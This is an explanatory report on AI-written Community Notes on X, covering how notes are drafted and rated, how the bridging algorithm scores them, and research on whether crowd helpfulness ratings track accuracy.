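# Evaluating the grounding and accuracy of AI-written fact-checks: what platform helpfulness ratings can and cannot measure

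## How AI-written fact-checks are proposed, rated and shown

Community Notes is the social network X's fact-checking system. Volunteers, whom X calls contributors, write short notes with sources on posts they think are misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note publicly on the post once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful, according to its help page, and X's staff do not choose which notes appear.

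Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. At first, only a small group of US users could take part, and their notes appeared on a separate site, according to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of the public data by the R Street Institute, a think tank. In November 2022 the system was renamed and notes began to appear directly under posts. People wrote all the notes until 2025. In July of that year, X announced that it would let AI propose notes too and expected to admit the first automated accounts within the month, according to Engadget's *X will let AI write Community Notes*. X admitted them on September 2, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), in which X's engineers give the fullest account of how the AI side works.

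Meta runs a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and its *Community Notes* page presents the system as Meta's alternative to third-party fact-checking. TikTok and YouTube have their own versions.

An AI note writer is an automated account that proposes notes through X's public interface, while people still do the rating. Such accounts now write more than half of the notes that X's users see. The usual evidence that these notes are good is that raters called them helpful, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on the information raters see when they decide.

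### From request to draft

Suppose someone posts: "Alder County closed 12 of its 20 libraries last year." (The county is invented. The procedure is real.)

A reader who doubts the number can open the menu on the post and tap "Request Community Note". According to X's 2024 guide, *Request a Community Note*, only accounts with a verified phone number can do this, and they start with five requests a day. The allowance grows if a person's requests lead to helpful notes and can shrink if other people see no need for a note on those posts. Readers can also attach a link that they think shows what is wrong. Once a post has enough requests, an alert appears below it for "top writers", the contributors with the best record of helpful notes (*Request a Note*, 2025). Miller and colleagues found that only 3.5% of the human writers active in June 2026 met this standard. Human contributors can also write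 a note on any post at any time, without waiting for an alert.

AI writers can draw posts only from feeds that X builds from users' requests and sorts by how much demand there is for a note. In June 2026, the smallest feed held about 430 posts a day, each with several explicit requests. The largest held about 24,000 and included posts with a single indirect sign of doubt, such as a reply asking X's chatbot, "@grok is this true?" A new AI writer gets only the smallest feed, where the median post was ten hours old when it arrived, compared with three hours in the largest feed.

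This delay put early AI writers behind human writers. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer from November 2025 to January 2026. On posts that drew notes from both their system and people, 66% of the human notes came first. By June 2026 the order had changed, at least for X's own AI writer, which had the first surviving note on 60% of the posts where another writer, human or AI, also proposed one.

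Whoever runs the account decides how it gets from receiving a post to submitting a note. Li and Bakker's system searches the web and X, assesses whether the evidence warrants a note, writes one, and passes it through quality filters. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, describes a smaller operation for US election rumors, in which several models sort posts, write drafts and check each other's work, and DiResta approves each note before it goes out. Reading the sources turned out to be the hard part. State and local government websites often block automated visitors, so the bot may be unable to open the page on which an official has answered the rumor. It then has to wait for a journalist or fact-checker to repeat the answer elsewhere. A bot working on the Alder County post could easily have the same problem. If the county's site blocks it, it will cite a newspaper's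 account of the library report instead of the report itself.

In its guide for developers, X asks that each submission include the post's ID, a text of up to 280 characters with a source link, a classification of the post as misleading or not misleading, and, for a misleading post, tags that give the reason. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* lists some of these tags, including "unverified claim as fact" and "satire", which is for jokes that people might take literally. The writer also answers yes or no to whether the sources are trustworthy. R Street found that every AI note up to March 2026 had classified its post as misleading, compared with 82.4% of notes by human writers.

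Before any of a new AI writer's notes can collect ratings, the account must pass three automatic checks on its 50 latest notes. At least 95% must have links that load, and at least 98% must pass a classifier for harassment and abuse. A model that X trained on past ratings and outcomes must also score enough of them as the kind of note people find helpful. The link check confirms that a page exists at the address but doesn't examine what is on the page.

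### What raters see, and what can happen to the note

The note then goes to contributors. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), they must have been active on X for at least six months and have a verified phone number and a clean record. They see the post and the proposed note with its link. If an AI wrote the note, purple text on the rating form says so.

Raters mark a note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which count as 1, 0.5 and 0 in the scoring. They can also tick reasons for their rating. Birdwatch Archive reproduces a complete rating from X's public data, and the field names show all the available reasons. The favorable tags include being clear, citing good sources, addressing the claim, adding important context and using unbiased language. The longer list of unfavorable tags includes incorrect, sources missing or unreliable, irrelevant sources, missing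 key points, off topic, outdated, argumentative or biased, and note not needed. Raters can tag a note as incorrect, but there is no tag for correct.

X uses the ratings to score each note with a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The note then gets one of three statuses.

A note with the status "Currently Rated Helpful" (helpful status) appears under the post for everyone. In practice, this takes at least ten ratings. A note gets "Currently Rated Not Helpful" (not-helpful status) when raters of differing views have rejected it, and about five ratings can be enough. Every other note stays undecided at "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it.

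Most notes stay undecided. The share was 88% in October 2026, according to DiResta (2026) in *Briefing*, an item written with the staff of the news site Indicator, and it has hardly changed in three years. Notes can stay undecided for reasons other than quality. Some 54% of undecided notes in the data of Miller and colleagues had fewer than ten ratings, so they had no realistic chance of helpful status yet. Others have plenty of ratings, even mostly good ones, but only from one political side, and R Street describes a filter that holds such notes back. DiResta gives an example from the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, when a rumor spread that officials were rigging the count against one candidate, Spencer Pratt. The governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement all disputed the rumor, and fact-checkers quickly wrote about it. People and bots both proposed notes, but none reached helpful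 status.

The status names include the word "currently" because a note's status can change as X recomputes the scores with new ratings. For AI notes that got a verdict of helpful or not helpful, R Street put the median wait at six hours, though one verdict in ten took nearly two days. Writers can also delete their notes before any verdict, and X's own AI writer does this automatically when the early ratings look bad. A low count of not-helpful verdicts for an AI writer may therefore partly reflect quick deletion.

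Since February 5, 2026, some notes have been produced through a different process. X calls these collaborative notes, and their launch was covered in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A top writer flags a post and Grok drafts a note. Contributors rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words, and scoring can run after five ratings. Grok may then issue a new version, and is more likely to do so if raters have rejected the old one. The status locks after two weeks without changes. In the first three months, this process produced 19,146 versions on 10,600 posts. Collaborative notes can receive the same three statuses as other notes. They reached helpful status less often than notes by people alone or by AI alone,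 and De and colleagues point to a shortage of ratings as a main reason.

### How much of what X shows is AI-written

AI writers submitted 93 notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. According to R Street, they wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of notes with helpful status over the seven months to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all publicly visible notes, according to Indicator.

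Indicator reasonably assumed at the time that hobbyists and researchers ran these accounts. When X's engineers published their paper and code in the autumn, it emerged that X itself ran the accounts behind most of the published notes. In September 2026, according to DiResta's *Briefing* item, six X-run accounts wrote 55% of all notes with helpful status and more than 90% of AI writers' submissions. All AI writers together must therefore have written a little over 55% of the notes with helpful status.

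On 42% of the posts with a helpful note in June 2026, only AI writers had proposed notes. Miller and colleagues interpret this to mean that contributors saw the AI note, found it good, and felt no need to write another. That may be right, but human writers may also have missed some of those posts. Either way, if the AI note on such a post is wrong, readers will not find a correct human-written note beside it.

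### Four ways for a note to fail

This report distinguishes four qualities of a good note. Accuracy is whether the note's claims about the world are true. Grounding is whether the sources it cites support those claims. Relevance is whether the note addresses what the post claims. Need is whether the post would mislead people without a note.

In the Alder County example, suppose the county actually closed two libraries, and the library service's annual report lists both. A sound note would read "Alder County closed two of its 20 libraries last year, not 12" and link to the report. Each of the four variants below has a single fault.

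| What fails | Text of the note | Page behind the link |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Alder County closed three of its 20 libraries last year, not 12." | A local news story that gives the number as three, by mistake |
| Grounding | "Alder County closed two of its 20 libraries last year, not 12." | The library service's opening hours, with nothing about closures |
| Relevance | "Alder County raised its library budget by 4% last year." | The annual report, which contains that figure |
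| Need | The sound note, word for word, but under a joke: "Alder County closed 12 of its 20 libraries last year and all 12 were the one on my street." | The annual report, which lists the two closures |

Without opening the link, a rater could see that the budget note doesn't address the number of closures. Raters could also catch the problem with the note under the joke, though they will differ about who might be fooled by the joke. In R Street's data, this complaint, "note not needed", was the most common reason for rating an AI note not helpful, at 50.6% of such ratings. R Street's examples are similar to the invented ones. One AI note correctly identified the origin of a meme character under a post that was only making a pop-culture joke. Another accurately stated that a public figure was at a security conference in Germany, but the post was about the discussion there, not about where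 anyone was.

The note with the opening-hours link is a different matter. Its text is identical to the sound note's, it happens to be true, and the link goes to an official site. Only someone who clicks through and reads the page will find out that the evidence is missing. And for the note that gives the number as three, clicking makes things worse, because the news story confirms the error. To catch it, a rater needs a second source or has to know the county's libraries. (With dozens of raters, one of them might. This is a real advantage of a crowd, but it is hard to count on for a claim about something obscure.)

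The tags "incorrect", "irrelevant sources", "off topic" and "note not needed" nominally cover all four faults. But a tag records what the rater believed, not whether the rater opened the link. On AI notes, 59.2% of the helpful ratings carried the tag "cites good sources". A rater might choose that tag after reading the whole cited article, or after only noticing that the link went to Reuters.

Ratings measure how readers receive a note. That reception must depend partly on whether the note is true, since some raters check it and some already know the subject. Ratings alone cannot show how much it depends on truth, or what else someone would have to measure to know whether a note is true and its sources support it.

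## What the scoring algorithm measures

In the 2021 pilot, the note with the largest number of "helpful" ratings won. Because contributors rated along party lines, this favored whichever political side had more raters. X then adopted the bridging algorithm to correct for this (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). The algorithm estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters' viewpoints, removes that part, and scores the note on what remains. The remaining approval can come from the note being true, but it can also have other causes.

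### How ratings become a score

The core of the algorithm is a matrix factorization, a method that online shops and film services use to predict what a customer will like. It predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept reflects how much more or less generous this rater is. The rater factor places the rater on the main axis of disagreement, and the note factor shows which end of that axis the note appeals to. When the rater and the note lean the same way, their factors have the same sign, so the product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note intercept is the approval that these other terms don't explain. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), whose authors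 include X staff, describes this intercept as the note's helpfulness score.

X infers the factors from the ratings themselves, without labeling raters as left or right, because people who like and dislike the same notes get similar numbers. According to Li and Bakker, negative factors go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X uses only one axis "to avoid overfitting" (fitting noise as if it were a pattern). One axis is a fairly reasonable simplification for US politics. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that a single dimension accounts for over 83% of the variation in roll-call votes in Congress. But two people at the same point on that axis can also share a prejudice about, say, a foreign country, and the model has no term for that.

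This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula works. The overall mean plus the rater intercept is 0.3 for everyone, and there are two camps, with rater factors of −0.8 and +0.8. The ratings are camp averages, so 0.9 could mean that nine raters in ten chose "helpful" and one chose "not helpful". The example leaves out the penalties discussed below.

| Note | Camp at −0.8 | Camp at +0.8 | Note intercept | Note factor |
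|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder County closed two libraries (true) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A note that pleases one camp | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Alder County closed three libraries (false) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both camps rate the first note 0.6 above the baseline of 0.3. Because they agree, the whole 0.6 goes into the intercept. The first camp rates the second note 0.65 above the baseline, and the second camp rates it 0.15 below. The intercept is the midpoint, 0.25. A note factor of −0.5 explains the gap by adding 0.4 to the predicted rating in the first camp and subtracting 0.4 in the second.

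If nine in ten of the second note's raters come from the camp that likes it, its plain average is 0.87, almost as good as the first note's 0.9, and it could easily have won in the pilot. Its intercept is still 0.25. The algorithm was built to keep a lopsided mix of raters from raising a note's intercept, and it does this well.

The third note is the false one from the library example, with a link to the news story that made the same mistake. If it fools both camps equally, it gets the same score as the true note. The calculation uses only who rated which note and how they rated it, not the note's text or the linked page. The note that cites the library's opening hours would therefore also score 0.6 if raters liked the sentence and didn't open the link.

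### The penalty on notes with few ratings

The algorithm estimates all these numbers together by minimizing the error in its predicted ratings plus a penalty for large values. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula in which the penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors. The model therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint and only the rest to the note.

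The penalty has a side effect on notes that few people have rated. Goyal and colleagues write the score, with everything else held fixed, as:

note intercept = sum of adjusted ratings ÷ (number of ratings + penalty)

An adjusted rating is a rating minus the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term. If the penalty is 5, a value invented to keep the arithmetic easy, a note whose adjusted ratings average 0.6 scores 3 ÷ 10, or 0.30, after five ratings. It scores 0.40 after ten ratings and 0.57 after a hundred, even though the note hasn't changed and raters like it just as much.

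To compare AI and human notes fairly, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, which left about eight ratings per note. When they recomputed the scores, the share of AI notes with helpful status dropped from 13.1% to 2.4%, and the share of human notes from 18.0% to 1.9%. The smaller sample covered fewer posts, but Li and Bakker attributed the drop to the loss of ratings. A difference between two writers' helpful rates can therefore partly reflect how many people saw their notes.

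### From score to status

Under the basic rule, X shows a note if its intercept is above 0.4 and its note factor is between -0.5 and 0.5. Truong and colleagues took these values from the algorithm's documentation and used the code X published in June 2025. Both library notes in the table pass, but the one-sided note fails both tests.

*COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper about a dataset of notes, outlines several further steps around this rule. The main model leaves out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten. The algorithm computes provisional statuses, drops unreliable raters, and fits the model again. It then adds made-up ratings to see how far a few more votes could move each score. X runs several versions of this procedure on different slices of the data, such as regions and topics. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) analyzes data to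 June 2026, in which the standard version and three major variants accounted for 89.4% of published notes.

The step that drops unreliable raters matters most for accuracy. It keeps a rater if at least two thirds of their ratings match the status that the algorithm gives the notes. This should remove people who rate at random or out of spite. But because it tests agreement with the crowd, it could also remove someone who opened every link and so kept rejecting popular notes with bad sources.

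One rule does measure something closer to accuracy. The algorithm estimates how likely each rater is to tag a given note as incorrect. If the tag is "surprisingly popular" among raters who would not be expected to use it on that note, the note needs a higher score to reach helpful status, and a strong enough signal blocks it from that status, according to the Community Notes scoring guide (2025). For the note about three closures, a handful of raters who know Alder County might be enough to trigger the rule. This seems sensible, because an objection from someone expected to like the note is hard to dismiss as partisan.

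A note saying that a post is *not* misleading can never get helpful status, whatever its ratings. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, found this rule when they audited the scoring code as it stood in August 2026. They also looked at posts that users had asked Grok to verify. On those posts, 60.6% of the ratings on "not misleading" notes were "helpful", against 50.0% on notes that called the post misleading, but X displayed none of the "not misleading" notes. The rule has little effect on AI writers, which almost always classify posts as misleading, but it does affect any count of hidden notes. About a fifth of the 3.13 million notes written by October 2026 said the post was not misleading and so had no chance of being shown.

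### When agreement is evidence of truth

The argument for trusting a crowd goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each of 11 people has a 60% chance of judging a note correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 75% of the time. With 101 people, it is right about 98% of the time.

Both conditions are essential. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 11 is wrong 75% of the time, and a bigger crowd does worse. If all 101 people rely on the same mistaken news story, their majority is no more accurate than one person. Goyal and colleagues say that the theorem's assumptions rarely hold in practice, least of all in politics.

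Bridging addresses one important reason that raters' errors aren't independent, which is that members of a political camp tend to make the same mistakes. A tenth approval from the same camp therefore adds little evidence, while an approval from the other camp adds much more because its members' mistakes usually lean the opposite way.

Suppose each camp approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. One camp's approval then multiplies the odds that a note is accurate by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7. If the camps' errors are independent, approval from both multiplies the odds by about 7. If they make exactly the same errors, the second approval doesn't change the odds.

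Opponents can make the same errors. Hardly anyone on either side knows how many libraries Alder County closed, so both camps judge the note by whether it sounds right and names a respectable source. If nobody opens the link, a note with a useless source is as likely to win approval as one with a good source, so the multiplier for grounding is exactly 1, however many people rate the note. The camps may also influence each other. Li and Bakker mention that a rater may learn something from one note on a post and then judge the next note by it.

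Consensus also breaks down when the camps disagree about the facts. A true note about a disputed election result may please one side and anger the other. The model will attribute that split to viewpoint and give the note a large factor and a low intercept. This error hides true notes rather than showing false ones. Mohammadi and colleagues cite research finding that accurate notes on more polarizing subjects were less likely to reach helpful status. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which reported that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US election.

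### The case for scoring by agreement

Even so, the case for bridging is strong. Partisanship is a large source of error. In the research that Mohammadi and colleagues review, it often predicted a contributor's judgment better than the content did. An algorithm that filters out most of it therefore removes an obstacle to accuracy, even if others remain. It also does this without anyone at X deciding what is true, which matters because much of the public no longer trusts the obvious alternative, a panel of professional fact-checkers.

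Trust is also valuable in itself. A correct note that half its readers dismiss as propaganda will change few minds among the people who most need the correction. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), a study of Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, quotes a definition of bridging methods as those that aim to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". By that standard, approval from both camps is the goal, and accuracy is one way to win it. Li and colleagues extend the argument to AI writers. They argue that people trust Community Notes because of who evaluates the notes, so it matters much less whether a person or an AI wrote them.

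This is a good reason to use the score to decide what to publish, but a weaker reason to believe that published notes are true. A false note that both sides accept builds trust just as well as a true one, at least until someone finds the mistake. Li and colleagues warn that if helpfulness and accuracy diverge, polished but misleading notes could become more likely to pass the threshold.

### Are shown notes accurate, and are accurate notes shown?

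People who argue about whether Community Notes "works" are often answering different questions. Some are asking what share of the shown notes are accurate, and others what share of the accurate notes are shown. A system can do very well on one measure and badly on the other.

In an example with invented numbers, 800 of 1,000 proposed notes are accurate. X shows 12% of the accurate notes and 2% of the inaccurate ones. The notes then become more persuasive but no more accurate, and the share of inaccurate notes that X shows rises to 6%.

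| | Accurate notes shown (of 800) | Inaccurate notes shown (of 200) | Share of all notes shown | Accuracy of shown notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 96 | 4 | 10.0% | 96% |
| After | 96 | 12 | 10.8% | 89% |

In the first row, 96% of the notes readers see are accurate, but 704 of the 800 accurate notes (88%) stay hidden. About 78% of the hidden notes are accurate, compared with 80% of all proposed notes, so a note's failure to reach helpful status is almost no evidence that it is inaccurate.

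The second row matters more for AI writers. X shows three times as many inaccurate notes as before, but the share of notes that reach helpful status rises from 10.0% to 10.8%, which someone tracking that share might report as an improvement. Someone would have to check the accuracy of a sample of the shown notes to find the problem, because the ratings would not reveal it.

The real figures that correspond to 12% and 2% are hard to find, but Wack and Warren's data offer a rough hint. They took posts for which someone had written a note calling the post misleading, and compared X's decisions about showing the notes with Grok's verdicts on the posts. X showed such a note on 27.5% of the posts Grok rated false and 15.5% of those it rated true. A note that calls a true post misleading is often wrong, so this suggests that raters favor accurate notes, but by a factor of less than two, compared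 with six in the invented example. With the smaller factor, the accuracy of the shown notes in the example drops to about 88%.

The true factor is probably larger than that, because Grok makes mistakes, which blurs the comparison. Also, 37.4% of the displayed notes on posts that Grok judged true dealt only with issues such as framing, missing context or side details. Such a note can be accurate even when the post's central claim is true.

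### Biased and coordinated raters

Truong and colleagues used simulations to test how well the algorithm works when raters are biased or hostile. For each of more than 15,000 datasets, they gave every simulated note a "true" helpfulness and a political lean, generated ratings, ran X's published code on them, and compared the notes it selected with the ones it should have selected.

The algorithm performed very well with complete information. In a test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, it hid only 1.3% of the helpful notes, and 7.0% of the notes it published were unhelpful. But people on X rate only a tiny fraction of notes. In simulations with this pattern, where there were 20,000 notes and each rater covered less than 1% of them on average, the algorithm hid roughly 40% or more of the helpful notes, even though all the raters were honest. It hid over 80% of the helpful notes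 when raters differed a lot in generosity. When the notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of those it published were unhelpful.

These rates partly overstate the problem. In the simplest case, published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that deserved publication, which suggests most wrongly published notes fell just short of the threshold.

Hostile raters did more serious damage. When about 12% of raters consistently voted down notes they recognized as helpful, even without coordinating, the only notes published were unhelpful. The filter for unreliable raters failed at about the same point, because by then the hostile raters had shifted the consensus it used to check them.

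A coordinated group that attacked only notes with one political lean had to make up about 20% of raters to hide all of them, while the other side's notes were shown as usual. If honest raters were already polarized or rated mainly notes from one side, a group as small as 5% of raters could hide 90% of the targeted notes.

People do coordinate ratings. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel called Shadow of Ezra, with over 160,000 subscribers, whose owner had posted an unfounded claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. A note refuting the claim reached helpful status in about three hours. The owner asked subscribers to rate the note not helpful, and about a day later it had lost that status. It is not certain that the appeal caused the loss, because notes also lose helpful status during routine rescoring, as *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) explains. The Tow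 Center, a journalism research institute, found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and one other.

*Gaming Consensus* (2026) lists several defenses X has added against this kind of manipulation, including detection of groups that rate the same notes together and a waiting period in which provisionally helpful notes collect more ratings. Truong and colleagues mainly tested the basic scoring method and the rater filter, so their percentages are better read as a warning about the core design than as an estimate of how many people it would take to manipulate X's current system. Their raters also disagree along a single axis, as the algorithm assumes, which makes the test easier for the algorithm than real-world rating.

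A more basic limit is that simulations of this kind cannot show whether people find true notes more helpful than false ones. "True helpfulness" in these simulations is a number that the researchers assigned, and honest raters respond to it directly. Recovering this number perfectly would show only that the algorithm infers raters' opinions correctly.

### Giving some raters more weight

Once the current model has accounted for viewpoint, it counts everyone's rating equally. Goyal and colleagues propose adding a number for each rater, called quality sensitivity, which measures how closely the person's adjusted ratings have followed the notes' estimated scores in the past. Raters with higher quality sensitivity get more influence, so someone who clicks at random gets less.

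Goyal and colleagues show that the simpler approach of giving more weight to raters whose behavior the model predicts well would backfire. Committed partisans are the most predictable raters because they always side with their camp, so they would gain influence.

They tested their method on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings to do as well as the current model. It also performed better under simulated coordinated attacks. Scoring notes with fewer ratings would help because many notes never collect enough.

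But "doing as well" here means getting close to the score that a note would reach with a great many ratings. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they use this standard because nobody has a list of notes' true quality to compare against. The method therefore reaches the crowd's eventual opinion sooner, whether or not that opinion is right.

The proposed formula could even make some errors worse. Suppose ten people rate the false note about three library closures, again with a baseline of 0.3 and no political divide. Seven accept it and rate it 1. The other three look up the annual report and rate it 0. With equal weights, and ignoring the penalty, the note scores 0.40, just too low for X to show it. Now suppose those three often check sources and have often disagreed with the majority, so their sensitivity is 0.5 while everyone else's is 1. The note then scores 0.57, well above what it needs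 to be shown.

That case is deliberately unfavorable. Most people who often disagree with the crowd are probably careless or partisan rather than unusually diligent, and a careful rater who usually agrees with the crowd would keep a normal weight. But the algorithm cannot use ratings alone to distinguish a rater who is often wrong from one who is often right when the crowd is wrong. It would also need at least some notes whose accuracy someone had established by other means.

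## Experiments on whether lay judgments track accuracy

Several research teams have compared lay people's judgments of accuracy with the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, mostly using news articles rather than notes. In good conditions, the average judgment of one or two dozen untrained people comes surprisingly close to a professional's.

### Crowds against fact-checkers

The most encouraging result comes from *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021). Facebook supplied 207 articles that its systems had flagged for checking. The researchers recruited 1,128 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks. Each person read the headline and opening of 20 randomly assigned articles and rated their accuracy, taking about 36 seconds per article. Three professional fact-checkers researched the same 207 articles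 in detail.

All three professionals put an article in the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) only 49.3% of the time. Their accuracy scores had an average correlation of 0.62 across all articles and 0.56 for political ones, where 0 is no relation and 1 is perfect agreement.

Eight laypeople, balanced by party, came near this level when they could see who had published the article. Their average score correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which is not significantly different from 0.62. Without the publisher's name, it took twelve people to come that close. With 22 people who could see the name, the correlation reached 0.66.

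It is tempting to conclude that 22 laypeople beat an expert, but the comparison flatters the crowd. The 0.62 compares one fact-checker with another, and each has personal quirks. The 0.66 compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, in which some of those quirks cancel out. Suppose a fourth fact-checker agreed with each of the other three at 0.62, and all of them spread their scores about equally. The fourth person's correlation with the average of the three would be:

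0.62 × √3 ÷ √(1 + 2 × 0.62) ≈ 0.72

By that standard, the crowd of 22 nearly matches a single professional, which is impressive for people who read only a headline and a sentence or two.

Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 people who knew each article's publisher rated the true one higher 86% of the time. The figure was at least 90% for articles the fact-checkers agreed on unanimously and below 80% for the rest. Allen and colleagues stress that individual participants often misjudged articles even when the crowd did well.

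Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) got a less encouraging result in *Moderating with the Mob*. Ordinary people and professional fact-checkers evaluated 135 popular stories within 72 hours of publication. *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), by two members of the team, reports that a single professional agreed with the most common verdict of the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds stayed below 63% when the researchers combined their answers by simple rules, and crowds made up only of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine-learning method for combining the answers reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the same test articles.

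Sanderson and Tucker suggest three reasons for the gap between the two studies. The stories in their study all came from low-quality outlets known for publishing false news, while Facebook's set also included mainstream sources. Their raters saw the stories when they were new, often before anyone had debunked them, while many of Facebook's articles were months or years old. Their raters also saw the full article rather than just the headline and opening.

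The last of these probably doesn't explain the worse result, because people judge fresh news more accurately when they have the full article, as the experiments in *Testing the Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News* found. The outlets and the timing are likelier causes, and both matter for Community Notes. Posts are often only hours old when writers receive them, and the false ones often make claims that no reputable source has covered yet. Godel's crowds are therefore a better guide than Allen's to how raters will do on breaking news, though Allen's are the better guide for a rumor that has been around for a year.

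### Does searching for evidence help?

None of Allen's raters had to look anything up. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) tested whether doing so would help. Liberal and conservative crowd workers judged 374 articles under three sets of instructions. One group read each article and gave a verdict. A second group first searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group reviewed the second group's links instead of searching.

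Both kinds of research reduced partisan disagreement, and searching brought the workers' ratings closest to the journalists'. A panel of 16 or more workers who had searched predicted another journalist's rating better than a panel of three journalists did. This comparison is fairer than the one with 0.62 because neither panel includes the journalist whose rating it predicts.

In an article from the University of Michigan School of Information, Resnick said crowd workers' judgments may be a reasonable substitute for the truth when a panel of journalists is too expensive, but "only if you ask the crowdworkers to do some searching" first.

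*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which people who searched online to evaluate false articles became more likely to believe them. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality results. The experiments on fresh news also found that encouraging people to search raised their belief in both true and false stories.

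These findings can all be right. A search helps if the first results are good and hurts if they repeat the error, as the local story about Alder County's closures does. A panel can still improve on average if searching helps with more articles than it hurts. Resnick's workers also had to pick their best piece of evidence, which may have made them more careful than people who only glance at the results.

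X doesn't require raters to search or to click the note's link. Some will do both anyway, but X's raters as a whole are probably closer to the group that only read and judged.

### Accuracy and helpfulness are different questions

Community Notes requires about ten ratings before a note can reach helpful status, and Allen's crowds did well with eight to twelve, so crowd size is not the platform's main problem. The bridging algorithm also provides some of the political balance that Allen and colleagues achieved by choosing whose ratings to average.

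The bigger difference is that all three crowd studies asked participants whether an article was accurate, false or misleading, while X asks raters whether a note is helpful. A rater can think a note is true but unhelpful, as with a correction under an obvious joke, or find it helpful because it reads well and seems to settle the matter. The crowd studies don't show how often judgments of accuracy and helpfulness differ.

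Another difference is that Allen's participants rated the articles they were given, while contributors on X choose which notes to rate. Allen and colleagues name Birdwatch as a design to which their results might not extend, because letting people choose could make it easier to coordinate attacks. Choice can also bring in raters who know the subject. A librarian from Alder County is more likely to rate a note about the county's libraries, although someone angry about the library closures is too.

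One experiment is to ask the same people to judge both the accuracy and the helpfulness of the same notes. *GitSearch* (2026), a project on generating notes with AI, includes an evaluation form for this. Evaluators answer whether the information in a note is correct and whether its sources exist, directly support it and are credible. They then answer two questions on relevance and completeness and rate the note's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Researchers can use the answers to count notes that score 4 or 5 for helpfulness even though evaluators said the sources don't support them.

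The order of the questions limits what the form can show about X, though. Evaluators rate helpfulness after they have had to check the facts and sources, so their ratings are likely to follow accuracy more closely than those of a contributor who has read two sentences on a phone. A better test would give one group only the helpfulness question and another only the accuracy questions, then compare the results note by note.

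A preference for AI-written notes is hard to interpret without a separate measure of accuracy. In *Supernotes* (2024), recruited participants compared AI-written notes with the best existing notes on the same posts and rated the AI-written ones more helpful 75.2% of the time. They may have preferred those notes because they were more accurate, more complete or just easier to read.

The reasons that X's own raters give are a further hint. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) tested whether raters' reasons for judging the top note on each post changed as the post's claim became harder to check. On harder claims, raters complained slightly more often that the note was missing key points, but they were no more likely to call it incorrect or badly sourced. The paper's explanation is that evidence against such claims exists but is too incomplete for anyone to write a clean rebuttal.

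That is plausible, but raters may also be missing errors. They can spot a gap just by reading the note, but they can rarely spot an error that way. So the share of notes tagged "incorrect" could stay flat even if harder claims lead to more errors. This would fit the suggestion in *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) that voters often reward fluent writing over factual rigor. The data on tags alone can't show which explanation is right.

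### How AI fact-checks change readers' beliefs

A fact-check is meant to change its readers' minds, and its raters are also readers. If a wrong fact-check is as convincing as a right one, many raters will approve it because it convinced them.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test using ChatGPT 3.5. The researchers showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, while others also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT or by people. The main outcome was discernment, the share of true headlines that a person believes minus the share of false headlines they believe.

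Human fact-checks raised discernment by about 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points, a change not statistically distinguishable from zero, but they did harm in particular cases. When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it fell by almost 13 points. When ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by about 9 points, although only two headlines fell into that group.

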